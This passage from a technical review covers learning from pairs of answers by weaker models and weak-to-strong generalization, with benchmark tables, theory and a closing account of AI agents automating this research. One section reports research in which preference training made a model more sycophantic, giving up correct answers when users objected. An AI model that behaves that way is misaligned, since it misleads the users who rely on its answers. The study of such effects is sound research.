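With $\beta = 0.1$ the exponent is 10, so an answer that the first model writes twice as often as the second would gain a factor of $2^{10}$, about 1,000, over an answer that both write equally often. Real training stops well short of this limit, but it still moves the student towards whatever distinguishes the two models. The pairs contain no information about how far the student should move.

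Anyone can see that 81 headings are too many. Excessive detail or confidence would be harder to spot.

### Model size instead of a judge

The full-scale test used Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for post-training. To build its preference data, a pool of 22 models, including GPT-4o and some with around 70 billion parameters, answers 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the student model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. They replaced the pool with two small models (called teachers below) and, instead of scoring the answers, always labeled the larger teacher's answer as the better one. Generating the data this way took about 6% as much computation as the original method.

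| Preference data | Preferred teacher's average | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | many stronger models | 63.0 |

These are averages over 11 benchmarks. The 0.4-point lead over the original data means little, because it disappears without AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. Still, it is striking that answers from two models that would run on a laptop worked as well as data that needed GPT-4o.

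Qwen 3B has about the same average score as the student, but it is the stronger model on seven of the 11 benchmarks. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it scores 63.1 against the student's 31.2, so the student's 11-point gain there could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. On the four benchmarks where Qwen 3B was weaker, the student gained 2.6 points on average, with most of the gain in following instructions.

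The Llama pair gives cleaner evidence. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the two teachers scored 75.7% and 44.4%, and the student scored 76.0% before training. Imitating the better teacher lowered the student's score to 70.3%, while DPO on the paired answers raised it to 81.5%.

Geng and colleagues also ran the control missing from the experiments on wrong-over-wrong pairs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its own answers to those of the 3B model, so no preferred answer was beyond its ability. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the pairs, it fell to 63.2 instead. The differences are small but in the predicted directions, whereas in *Decomposing the Delta* even reversed pairs helped a little.

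Model size was a decent substitute for a judge. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, its labels matched the size rule's 80.5% of the time, and training on GPT-4o's labels gave a slightly lower average (62.9) than training on the size rule's. The rule only works within a model family. For instance, Gemma2-2B easily beats the older Qwen1.5-4B despite having half the parameters.

Later work applied delta learning to reasoning models. *Decomposing the Delta* trained Nemotron-8B on pairs of answers from two small reasoning models, s1-7B and s1-3B, without checking any of them. This worked about as well as training on answers from the far stronger DeepSeek-R1, with a verifier deciding which were correct. *Olmo 3* (2025) used delta learning to train a full release of open models. Training further to imitate Qwen3-32B's reasoning made the model worse, but training on pairs that contrasted the same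 reasoning with much worse answers improved it.

### How wide the gap should be

Geng and colleagues formed all 21 possible pairs from seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and trained a student model on each pair's answers. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5 to measure the quality gap. Student performance rose with the gap up to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fell on the same curve, which helps explain why pairs from weak models could match its results.

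Two pairings, in which the 72B model wrote the preferred answers and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones, left the student worse than it was before training. In both, the student became less likely to write the preferred answers as well as the rejected ones. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers were much better than anything the student would write, so making them less likely removed good behaviour. A narrow gap between the two models is probably not the whole explanation, since training on 32B answers preferred over 14B answers did not make the student worse.

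*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) takes the opposite view of what drives learning. It argues that the quality of the preferred answers limits DPO, and that a wide gap helps mainly because it tends to come with better preferred answers. The 21 pairs support this only up to a point. Students gained less when the preferred answers came from Qwen 1.5B, which is much weaker than the student, but once the preferred teacher was about as good as the student, stronger teachers added little. DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model even beat imitation of the 72B model. (The student had already imitated strong models in an earlier stage, so there may have been little left to gain that way.)

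The plateau may also depend on which subject is tested. *Decomposing the Delta* kept s1-3B as the rejected teacher and tried increasingly strong preferred teachers, up to 49 billion parameters. The training questions were all mathematical, yet mathematics scores hardly changed as the gap widened, while science and coding scores kept rising. A developer who tests only on the training subject could therefore conclude too early that widening the gap doesn't help.

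### Why the difference between two poor teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple method for sorting inputs into two classes. An input is a list of $d$ random numbers $x$, and a model is a direction $\theta$ in the same space. The model answers 1 if $\langle\theta, x\rangle \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise. The correct answers come from a true direction $\theta^*$, and a model's error rate is its angle to $\theta^*$ divided by 180°. A student that is 80% accurate is 36° off, and teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy are 54° and 72° off. The cosines of these angles are $\alpha_0 = 0.81$ for the student, $\alpha_c = 0.59$ for the stronger teacher and $\alpha_r = 0.31$ for the weaker one.

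For each input, the better teacher gives a label $y_c$ and the worse one a label $y_r$. Training makes $y_c$ more likely and $y_r$ less likely. If $p$ is the student's probability of answering 1, the two updates combine to

$$(y_c - p)\,x \;-\; (y_r - p)\,x \;=\; (y_c - y_r)\,x$$

The student's own prediction cancels, and nothing happens when the teachers agree. Averaged over all inputs, the disagreements push the student along the difference between the teachers' directions (with both scaled to length 1):

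$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_c - y_r)\,x\big] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,(\theta_c - \theta_r)$$

This difference points partly towards the truth whenever the first teacher is better than the second, because its component along $\theta^*$, $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$, is then positive. The sign of that component doesn't depend on how good the teachers are in absolute terms.

The push also has a sideways component, which comes from the teachers' errors. Write $e_0$, $e_c$ and $e_r$ for the parts of the three models' directions at right angles to $\theta^*$. The theorem's condition for improvement, called C1, is

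$$\kappa = (\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;-\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle \;>\; 0$$

The first term is the useful signal. In the example it is 0.28 × 0.345, or about 0.096, and it shrinks as the student improves. The second term is the harm from reinforcing mistakes that the preferred teacher and the student both make.

To show that the harm is usually small, Geng and colleagues assume that the teachers' errors are random, and pick each teacher at random from all the directions with the right accuracy. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are almost perpendicular, so the second term is close to zero. They calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student.

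Language models are hardly random draws, since they learn from much of the same text and probably pick up many of the same misconceptions. Putting numbers into C1 shows when this matters. The overlap between two models' errors is the cosine of the angle between them, so 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The figures below give the size of the initial push towards the truth. The imitation column uses the same calculation without the worse teacher.

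| Better teacher's overlap with the student | Worse teacher's overlap with the student | Imitating the better teacher | Training on the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.03 | +0.14 |
| 0.6 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.13 |

If errors are unrelated, a little imitation of the 70% teacher would help more than the pair. The pair does better in the second row, where imitation misleads the student but subtracting the worse teacher removes the mistakes all three models share. The third row is the dangerous one, because the preferred teacher shares the student's misconceptions and the rejected teacher doesn't. If the worse teacher's errors don't overlap with the student's at all, an overlap of 0.25 between the better teacher's errors and the student's is enough to cancel the benefit. This may be a reason to take both teachers from the same family, since their errors are then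 more likely to match.

The theorem also guarantees very little improvement in this example. If none of the three models' errors overlap, stopping training at the best point raises the student from 80% to about 80.2%. Training for about twice as long removes the gain, and training forever would leave the student at 57%, below both teachers. The theorem explains how two poor teachers can move a student in the right direction, but it doesn't explain a gain of six points on real benchmarks.

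### Whatever else separates the two models

A student trained on a single pair of teachers learns every consistent difference between them, wanted or not. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, work out how easily such a difference gives the label away. Suppose the preferred teacher's answers have some surface feature, such as bullet points, with probability $p_C$, and the rejected teacher's with probability $p_R$. Guessing the label from that feature alone succeeds with probability

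$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_C - p_R|$$

If one teacher uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, guessing the preferred answer from bullet points alone is right 75% of the time. More data from the same two teachers doesn't change this. With many teachers, one that often uses bullet points writes the preferred answer in some pairs and the rejected answer in others, so bullet points predict the preference less reliably.

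Real pairs have this problem. Qwen3-4B's answers were longer than Qwen3-0.6B's in 82% of cases. The OLMo 2 pairs showed no such difference in length, but for one of them a simple classifier that saw only formatting could still tell preferred from rejected answers on GSM8K fairly well. It scored 0.83 for that pair and 1 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Curci and colleagues think that students exploit these shortcuts. During training, students ranked single-pair data correctly about 27% more often than data from many models, yet improved less on benchmarks. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the original data, in which a judge ranked answers from many models, raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Training it on single-pair data lowered that score by 0.1 points on average.

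This is hard to reconcile with Geng and colleagues, who found that one Qwen pair matched the original OLMo 2 preference data on the 7B version of the same student (55.0 against 54.8). The two studies used different teachers, benchmarks and student sizes, so it isn't clear which of these differences matters. At the least, a developer shouldn't assume that any pair of models will work.

The original data also had two advantages, a judge and a larger pool of models. To separate their effects, Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark score and drew each pair from two different tiers, with no judge. Compared with single pairs, this raised the average gain from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma2-2B and from 0.6 to 1.5 for Qwen2-1.5B. A third student improved slightly and a fourth didn't. All four remained well behind students trained on the judged data, so variety accounts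 for only part of the difference. Sorting the models into tiers also required benchmarks with known answers, so the method still relies on some gold labels.

The unwanted differences can be more serious than formatting. Blank and colleagues studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model answers a factual question correctly and then switches to a wrong answer because the user objects. In the 7B version of Olmo 3, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during preference training. About half of the pairs in that stage set Qwen3-32B's answers over Qwen3-0.6B's, and the larger model gives in to users 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%. With the labels swapped, it fell to 0.6%. (Swapping isn't a usable remedy, since it also teaches the student to prefer worse answers.)

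A human reader would have noticed almost nothing wrong in the data. Only 11 of the roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none of those showed the model wrongly giving in. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had little effect. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread thinly over the whole dataset. However, they could largely predict a student's sycophancy rate from its two teachers' rates. The logarithm of the ratio between the teachers' rates explained 76% of the variation across 15 students.

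Safety followed the same pattern in Geng and colleagues' experiments. Harmful answers are easier to elicit from Qwen 3B than from Qwen 1.5B, and the student trained to prefer the 3B model's answers dropped from 90.1 to 74.7 on tests of how well it resists such attempts. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered this score, to 79.1, so the prompts probably caused part of the drop.

Before training, developers can check with fairly little effort whether the preferred teacher is worse than the rejected one in some respect that matters. If it is, the student will probably get worse in that respect too.

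### Several pairs at once

Different pairs of teachers have different strengths, so using several pairs should help. Sun, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), with Qwen3-8B as the student, on reasoning and question answering with a search tool. All the teachers scored below the student on average.

| Training data | Reasoning | Search |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.5 | 50.7 |
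| Best single pair | 77.2 | 53.7 |
| Two pairs, one after the other | 71.0 | 47.9 |
| All pairs mixed together | 74.9 | 52.8 |
| One training run per pair, then merged | 79.3 | 58.0 |

Each pair improved the student on its own, but mixing them was no better than using the best one. The mixture scored about the same as the average single pair, which suggests that variety alone helps little here.

Sun and colleagues succeeded by training on each pair separately. Each run produced an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the unchanged student, and they then merged the adapters into one. Each adapter represents its changes along its own internal directions, so they rotated these directions to line up as closely as possible before averaging. Plain averaging, without the rotation, also beat the best single pair on search (56.9) but not on reasoning (76.5).

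The merged student seems to combine habits from different teachers. A student trained on one pair of search models adapted its searches in 89% of cases but checked its information in only 5%. A student trained on a Qwen3 pair showed the opposite pattern, adapting its searches in 15% of cases and checking its information in 76%. Merging the two students produced one that adapted its searches in 57% of cases and checked its information in 61%.

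Sun and colleagues also compared the size rule with gold labels. In about four fifths of the pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so gold labels couldn't rank them. Among the rest, the larger model had the correct answer 85% to 89% of the time on search questions but only about 66% on reasoning questions. Despite these errors, training with the size rule raised the reasoning average by up to 4.7 points.

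The rule can also fail outright. A pair from ZeroSearch, a family of models that learned to search in a simulated environment, lowered the student's score on multi-step questions by 1.3 points, even though one model was more than twice the size of the other. A second family, trained by self-play, failed in a similar way. Sun and colleagues suspect that the two ZeroSearch models trained on tasks of different difficulty and so learned different things, in which case the larger model wasn't simply a better version of the smaller one. They needed reference answers to discover the problem. Without them, a developer would have to hope that the model that does better on easier questions also does better on hard ones.

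### Answers made worse on purpose

A developer with only one good model can create the quality gap by deliberately making one of its answers worse. An early example is *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024), which used such pairs to train a judge. A model answered a question normally, then wrote a similar but different question and answered that one. If the original question was how to cook rice in a pan, the model might write and answer one about cooking it in a microwave. The second answer is fluent and may be a good answer to the altered question, but it is a poor answer to the original one.

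The judge then compared the two answers up to 15 times, explaining its reasoning each time. For each pair, Wang and colleagues kept one explanation that ended in the right verdict. They dropped the pairs the judge never got right and trained it on the remaining explanations. They repeated this five times, using the improved judge to produce the next round of explanations. Llama-3-70B's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of judges, rose from 75.4 to 88.3. The same model reached 85.6 when trained on about 10,000 human annotations.

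The report on Seed1.5-VL, ByteDance's 2025 model for images and text, warns that a reward model trained on deliberately worsened answers may learn to recognise the editing pattern instead of quality. If every bad answer has the same flaw, the model can get every training label right by spotting that flaw. In Wang and colleagues' method, one model writes both answers, so style should be less of a clue to which answer was rejected than it is with two teachers. But every rejected answer addresses the wrong question, so a judge could succeed by checking relevance without checking whether the reasoning is correct.

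The results are consistent with that worry. The judge improved most on difficult chat comparisons (58.9 to 84.2) and safety (69.2 to 91.5), but only from 78.5 to 81.0 on reasoning. Its agreement with human preferences on another test, MT-Bench, rose only from 77.8% to 78.9%. When Wang and colleagues instead used reference answers to build pairs of right and wrong solutions to GSM8K problems, one round of training raised the reasoning score to 83.0.

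## Training a strong model on a weaker model's labels

A developer can also train a strong student directly on one weak model's labels, rather than on the difference between two weak models' answers. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) found that the student usually ends up better than its supervisor. They wanted to know how people could supervise models far more capable than themselves. Such models didn't exist yet, so they had small models supervise large ones.

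### The design and its score

Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned a small model, the weak supervisor, on gold labels for a task such as deciding whether an answer to a science question is correct. The supervisor then labelled new examples of the same task, and the researchers trained a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels alone. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on gold labels. This copy's score is called the ceiling because it shows how well the student could have done with those labels.

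Performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches gold-label training has a PGR of 1. In one of the paper's side experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that got 56.6% of test images right. A newer vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on gold labels. Its PGR is (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6), or about 0.415.

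PGR can mislead when comparing students. A smaller vision model in the same experiment reached only 60.7%, but its ceiling was 63.7%, so its PGR was higher (57.8%). PGR is also unreliable when the supervisor is nearly as good as the ceiling. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where supervisor and ceiling were less than 0.1 points apart, so a student that beat its supervisor by 0.82 points had a PGR of about 1,000%.

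### Good at classification, poor at reward modelling

The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The tasks were text classification (22 datasets), finding the best move in chess puzzles, and predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people prefer (reward modelling). Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely.

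| Task | PGR with plain training | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | An extra confidence term |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some pairs close in size | Passing labels up a chain of ever larger models |
| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to write the answers in the data |

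Reward modelling matters most for synthetic preferences, because a weak supervisor that labels preference pairs is doing this task. It also had the worst results. The extra training step raised performance gap recovered (PGR) by 10 to 20 points, but most of the gap remained. Burns and colleagues listed why reward modelling differed from text classification as an open question.

The confidence term made a big difference on text classification. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. The idea is to let the student disagree with its labels when it is sure of itself:

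$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\, \hat f(x)\big)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the student's probability of answering yes, $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's, $\hat f(x)$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and CE is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. Suppose the supervisor gives a 70% chance of yes and the student 10%. Plain training pulls the student towards 0.7, and so towards answering yes. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the target becomes 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35, and the student still answers no.

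Of course, this only helps if the student's first guess is better than the supervisor's label. The term made smaller students slightly worse.

### Why a student can beat its labels

The usual explanation is that pretraining has already given the student features that separate right answers from wrong ones, and the weak labels mainly indicate which of those features are relevant to the task. The supervisor's mistakes are harder to learn if they don't follow any feature the student readily uses. Consistent with this, in experiments by Burns and colleagues, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

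Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, make this exact for a simple case, a student that fits its labels as closely as a fixed set of features allows. Call the truth $f$ and the supervisor's labels $f + e$, where $e$ is the error. Let $P$ pick out the part of a function that the student's features can express and $Q$ the part they can't. The squared errors are then

$$\text{supervisor: } \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qe\|^2 \qquad\qquad \text{student: } \|Pe\|^2 + \|Qf\|^2$$

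The student reproduces the errors in its supervisor's labels that it can represent and filters out the rest, but it also misses any part of the truth it can't represent. It is more accurate than its supervisor whenever the error it filters out, $\|Qe\|^2$, is larger than the part of the truth it misses, $\|Qf\|^2$.

The most accurate supervisor therefore isn't always the best one. Suppose the student can't express part of the truth, which adds 1 to its error whichever supervisor it learns from (the numbers are invented). Supervisor A has an error of 10, but the student can express only 1 of it, while supervisor B has an error of 4, and the student can express all of it. The student ends up with an error of 1 + 1 = 2 if it trains on A's labels and 4 + 1 = 5 if it trains on B's, so A is the better supervisor even though its labels are much less accurate.

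Without gold labels, a developer can't tell whether a student has a lower error than its supervisor. Li and Cai construct two worlds in which the inputs, the supervisors' labels and the trained students are identical and only the truth differs, so no amount of unlabelled data can distinguish them. In one world, a supervisor has an error of 3.25 and its student does worse, at 4.25. In the other, the same supervisor has an error of 11.25 and its student does better, at 8.25. However, choosing among $m$ supervisors leaves at most $m - 1$ unknown quantities, regardless of how many features the student has, and a modest number of gold labels can estimate them.

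These results hold for students whose output depends linearly on their training labels, such as a simple classifier on top of a frozen model. Fine-tuning a whole language model is not linear, so the formulas don't apply to it, though the warning against choosing supervisors by accuracy alone probably still does.

In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that pretraining is essential for giving the student useful features. They model the student as a direction $w$ in $d$-dimensional space that has to find the true direction $v_*$. A random starting direction is almost perpendicular to $v_*$ (in 10,000 dimensions the overlap is typically about 0.01). For the hard tasks they consider, a student that starts there learns essentially nothing, even from gold labels, if the number of examples only grows in proportion to $d$. Pretraining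 helps by starting the student close enough to $v_*$ for training on the labels to move it closer.

They also tested hundreds of checkpoints from the pretraining of two open model families, Pythia and OLMo. Students from early checkpoints failed to beat their supervisors, and the ability to do so emerged fairly abruptly as pretraining went on.

In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a two-layer student network that has learned in pretraining only roughly where the relevant feature lies (a small subspace of $s$ dimensions). They prove that the student can learn the feature itself from the labels of a small specialised network. The number of examples needed grows as about $s^{3/2}$ and doesn't depend on the size of the full input space. Under certain conditions, the student also keeps its features for other tasks. Its precision is limited, however,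 partly by the specialised network's error.

### When the student copies the mistakes

A large network can express almost any error a small one makes. With unlimited data and training, it would reproduce the supervisor's labels exactly, and its PGR would be zero. The strong model can therefore outperform its supervisor only if training stops before that point.

The analysis by Yao, Wang and colleagues shows how the gain runs out. Let $D$ be the distance between the student and the truth. Near the truth, the pull of training in the right direction is at least

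$$\mu D^2 - \varphi D$$

where $\mu$ is the strength of the pull that gold labels would exert and $\varphi$ is a bound on the supervisor's systematic bias. This is positive only while $D$ is greater than $\varphi/\mu$. The student improves until it reaches about that distance, and then the supervisor's bias can cancel any further progress. More labels from the same supervisor don't help. (The region in which they can guarantee this is tiny, between 0.6° and 6.1° around the truth for the functions they worked out, though in simulations it extended to about 50°.)

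When Burns and colleagues trained reward models with much weaker supervisors, the students' accuracy often rose and then fell, rather than levelling off, well before they had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best point would have added about 5 points of PGR in reward modelling and 15 in text classification, but finding that point requires gold labels. On text classification, stopping when agreement with the weak labels peaked was about 10 points worse than stopping when accuracy on the gold labels peaked.

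*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives similar advice from error bounds. It recommends not training for too long and choosing a supervisor that is both accurate and well calibrated. Calibration lets the developer give less weight to doubtful labels.

### Weighting labels by the supervisor's confidence

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, apply this to preference pairs. They call their method confidence-weighted preference optimization. A small model with 125 million or 500 million parameters learns from a minority of human-labelled pairs to give each answer a score. It then labels the remaining pairs, and the student trains on them with DPO or a similar method. Each pair's loss is multiplied by a weight:

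$$C = 2\,\big(\sigma(s^+ - s^-) - 0.5\big)$$

Here $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the small model's scores for the answer it prefers and the one it rejects. A score difference of 2 gives a weight $C$ of 0.76, and a difference of 0.2 gives 0.10. If the small model is well calibrated, $\sigma(s^+ - s^-)$ is the probability that its label is right, so $C$ is the probability that the label is right minus the probability that it is wrong, which is zero when the two are equally likely.

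In the main comparison, the small model learned from 30% of the human labels, and all students trained on the other 70% of the pairs. The score is how often a separate reward model rated a student's answer above the one the same student gave before preference training. The table averages this score over four student sizes in each model family.

| Students and data | Human labels | Weak labels, equal weight | Weak labels, weighted |
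|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, chat | 59.9 | 61.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen, chat | 67.3 | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| OPT, summaries | 55.2 | 50.0 | 58.2 |
| Qwen, summaries | 58.1 | 58.7 | 63.4 |

Training on weighted labels from a tiny model also gave better results on average than training on the full set of human labels (70.6 against 65.1 for a Qwen student with 7 billion parameters). When only 20% of the pairs had human labels, the weighted labels led by 70.3 to 69.7, which is effectively a tie because each result comes from a single run. Human labels gave better results in a few settings, such as chat with the smallest OPT student.

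Surprisingly, a model that agrees with people only about 65% of the time is a better source of labels than the people themselves. One plausible reason is that human preferences are noisy, and a small model learns only their consistent patterns. The weighting then reduces the influence of close calls, where labels of any kind are least reliable.

But the measurement may also favour the weak labels. Before preference training, each student had learned to imitate the preferred answers in its own data, so the students trained on human labels had already learned from answers that people chose. If that made them better at the start, preference training had less room to improve them. Comparing the final models directly would be more convincing.

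Filtering labels by the supervisor's confidence is less useful when the supervisor is more accurate. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels with the highest supervisor confidence. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate and stopped helping at around 70% to 80%. The annotators in the newer study were 63% to 69% accurate, which is roughly the range where one would expect filtering to help.

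A developer with several weak supervisors can use their agreement to judge which labels are reliable. In *DC-W2S*, Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues (2026) train a judge to check individual steps of biological reasoning. They treat a label as most reliable if the supervisors agree on that step and on the 20 most similar steps. They report competitive results with fewer labelled steps. However, their supervisors had access to the correct final answer to each question, so the method reduces the need for expert labels on the steps but still requires an answer key. Agreement also doesn't reveal errors that all the supervisors share.

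### Judges on unfamiliar and harder problems

Most of these experiments train and test the student on the same kind of question. This is often unrealistic for hard tasks, because only the easier problems have gold labels. A developer might then train a judge on the easier problems and use it to train a student on the hard ones.

Sun, Yu and colleagues tried this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). They trained judges on competition mathematics problems of difficulty 1 to 3 and used them to score solutions to problems of difficulty 4 and 5. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 34.0% of a mixed test set, with human supervision only on easy problems. They argued that the ability to judge a solution carries over to harder problems better than the ability to write one. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024)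 found that training question-answering models on easy questions often worked about as well for hard questions as training on hard ones, whose labels tend to be noisier and more expensive.

Results on chess were less encouraging. Burns and colleagues trained models on easy puzzles with correct solutions. The models generally improved on puzzles somewhat harder than the training puzzles, but on the hardest ones (rated above 2,000) they did no better than before, or slightly worse. This fits the view that solving problems transfers less well than judging them, but it also suggests that training on easy problems helps only up to a certain difficulty.

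New problems can differ from training problems in more than difficulty. Le and colleagues tested reward models across three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness, which differ in their prompts, answer styles and rules for annotators. A weak teacher (1 or 1.7 billion parameters) learned from gold labels on half of one dataset and labelled the other half for a student with 8 billion parameters. The researchers then tested the student on that dataset and, without further training, on the other two of the same type.

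On average, students with plain training came within 1.0 points of the gold-label ceiling on familiar data but fell 6.4 points short on unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues rightly conclude that success on familiar data can hide fragility, but weak labels account for only about 1.2 of the 6.4 points. The rest would remain if the student had trained on gold labels from the same source, so the gap comes mostly from narrow training data.

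The paper's detailed results make weak supervision look better on unfamiliar data. The students beat their supervisors by an average of 1.2 points on the dataset they trained on and 2.4 points on the others, where they won 22 of 24 comparisons. The change of dataset evidently hurt the supervisors' performance even more than the students'.

Le and colleagues also tried to keep the student from drifting too far from the pretrained model. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises differences between the student's internal representation of an answer and that of a frozen copy of the pretrained model. This raised the student's average gain over its supervisor from 1.2 to 2.3 points on familiar data and from 2.4 to 3.4 on unfamiliar data, which supports the idea that much of the benefit comes from features the student already has. However, a Qwen student trained with ANCHOR on one helpfulness dataset ended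 up 2.6 points below its supervisor on another.

These reward models also did much better than those of 2023. On familiar data, plain training recovered about half of the average gap, compared with 10% for the 2023 models. But the gap was only about 2.2 points, because the teachers were modern models not far below the ceiling.

### Transferring what the weak model learned

Besides judging answers, a weak model can guide the student as it writes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers and training moves its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) points out that if this training succeeds completely with a weak teacher, the student becomes the weak teacher or something derived from it.

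In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a student model to imitate a smaller teacher that scored 51.3% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school pupils. The student's score fell from 56.7% to about 50%.

The small teacher had nevertheless learned something useful. Reinforcement learning had raised its own score from 28.5% to 51.3%. Feng and colleagues therefore transfer the change instead of the model. They compare the teacher after reinforcement learning, $\pi_T$, with the same model before it, $\pi_{T_{\text{ref}}}$, and reward the student for tokens that the training made more likely. The ideal result is

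$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_S(y)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y)}{\pi_{T_{\text{ref}}}(y)}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

where $\pi_S$ is the student at the start and $\alpha$ controls how far it may move. This has the same form as the result of DPO on pairs from a stronger and a weaker teacher, with the two versions of the small model as the teachers. Whatever the small model did badly both before and after its training cancels out.

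The student that imitation had harmed rose to 63.1%. Qwen3-4B, already far ahead of the teacher, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight A100 processors. Feng and colleagues compare this with a project that got similar results by applying reinforcement learning directly to the same model, using 32 A100s for at least a week.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) takes a similar approach. As *Allspark* (2026) describes it, the method adds a contrast between weak models to the student's own predictions and trains the student towards the sum. After training only on mathematics, the student's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose from 38.9 to 56.5, compared with 54.4 for plain distillation. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, the new method raised the score from 26.3 to 27.0, while plain distillation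 lowered it to 25.9.

These methods reduce the need for compute more than the need for gold labels. Feng and colleagues' small teacher improved through RLVR, so it needed gold labels. The methods would still help if gold labels exist only for problems that the small model can practise on and the training carries over to harder ones.

### Small models' mistakes and people's mistakes

The main objection to this research is that its results may not apply to human supervisors. Burns and colleagues used small models as a stand-in for humans who supervise superhuman systems, but a small model's errors may not resemble human ones. They point out that a superhuman model would probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including mistakes, because large models learn from vast amounts of human text. Nothing in pretraining makes GPT-4 similarly good at predicting a small model's errors.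 They also note that human writing in the pretraining data already covers many of the test tasks. Superhuman knowledge wouldn't appear in that data in the same way, and might be harder to draw out.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested two reasons its results might not carry over to future models: stronger students may copy their supervisor's errors more closely, and the students in its main experiments may have already seen similar tasks done by humans in pretraining. To test the second, it used AlexNet's predictions to train two vision models that had been pretrained without labels. They still recovered 41.5% and 57.8% of the gap between AlexNet's accuracy and the accuracy they reach when trained on correct labels, so weak labels can bring out abilities that the student never saw demonstrated.

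Burns and colleagues tested the first concern by adding the supervisor's verdict to every question, as a remark that the answer was correct or incorrect, which made copying the supervisor trivial. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain training, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence term. This is an extreme case, since no real model could predict its supervisor perfectly, but it shows that the gains depend on the student being bad at imitating the supervisor.

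They also reply more broadly that the setup can be improved step by step, for instance by checking whether labels from young schoolchildren give similar results. This is a reasonable research plan, but it doesn't make the existing numbers reliable forecasts. PGR measured with small models probably overestimates the PGR that human supervisors would achieve on tasks too hard for them. The objection is much weaker when the supervisor in practice is a small model, because the results then don't depend on an analogy between small models and humans.

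### Model agents work on the problem

Weak-to-strong training suits automated research because it has a single number to maximise, the PGR. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise the PGR of a small Qwen teacher and a larger Qwen student. Each copy could run experiments, share findings on a forum and submit methods to a server that returned their PGR. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days of tuning four known methods. The agents reached 0.97 on chat data after five more days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

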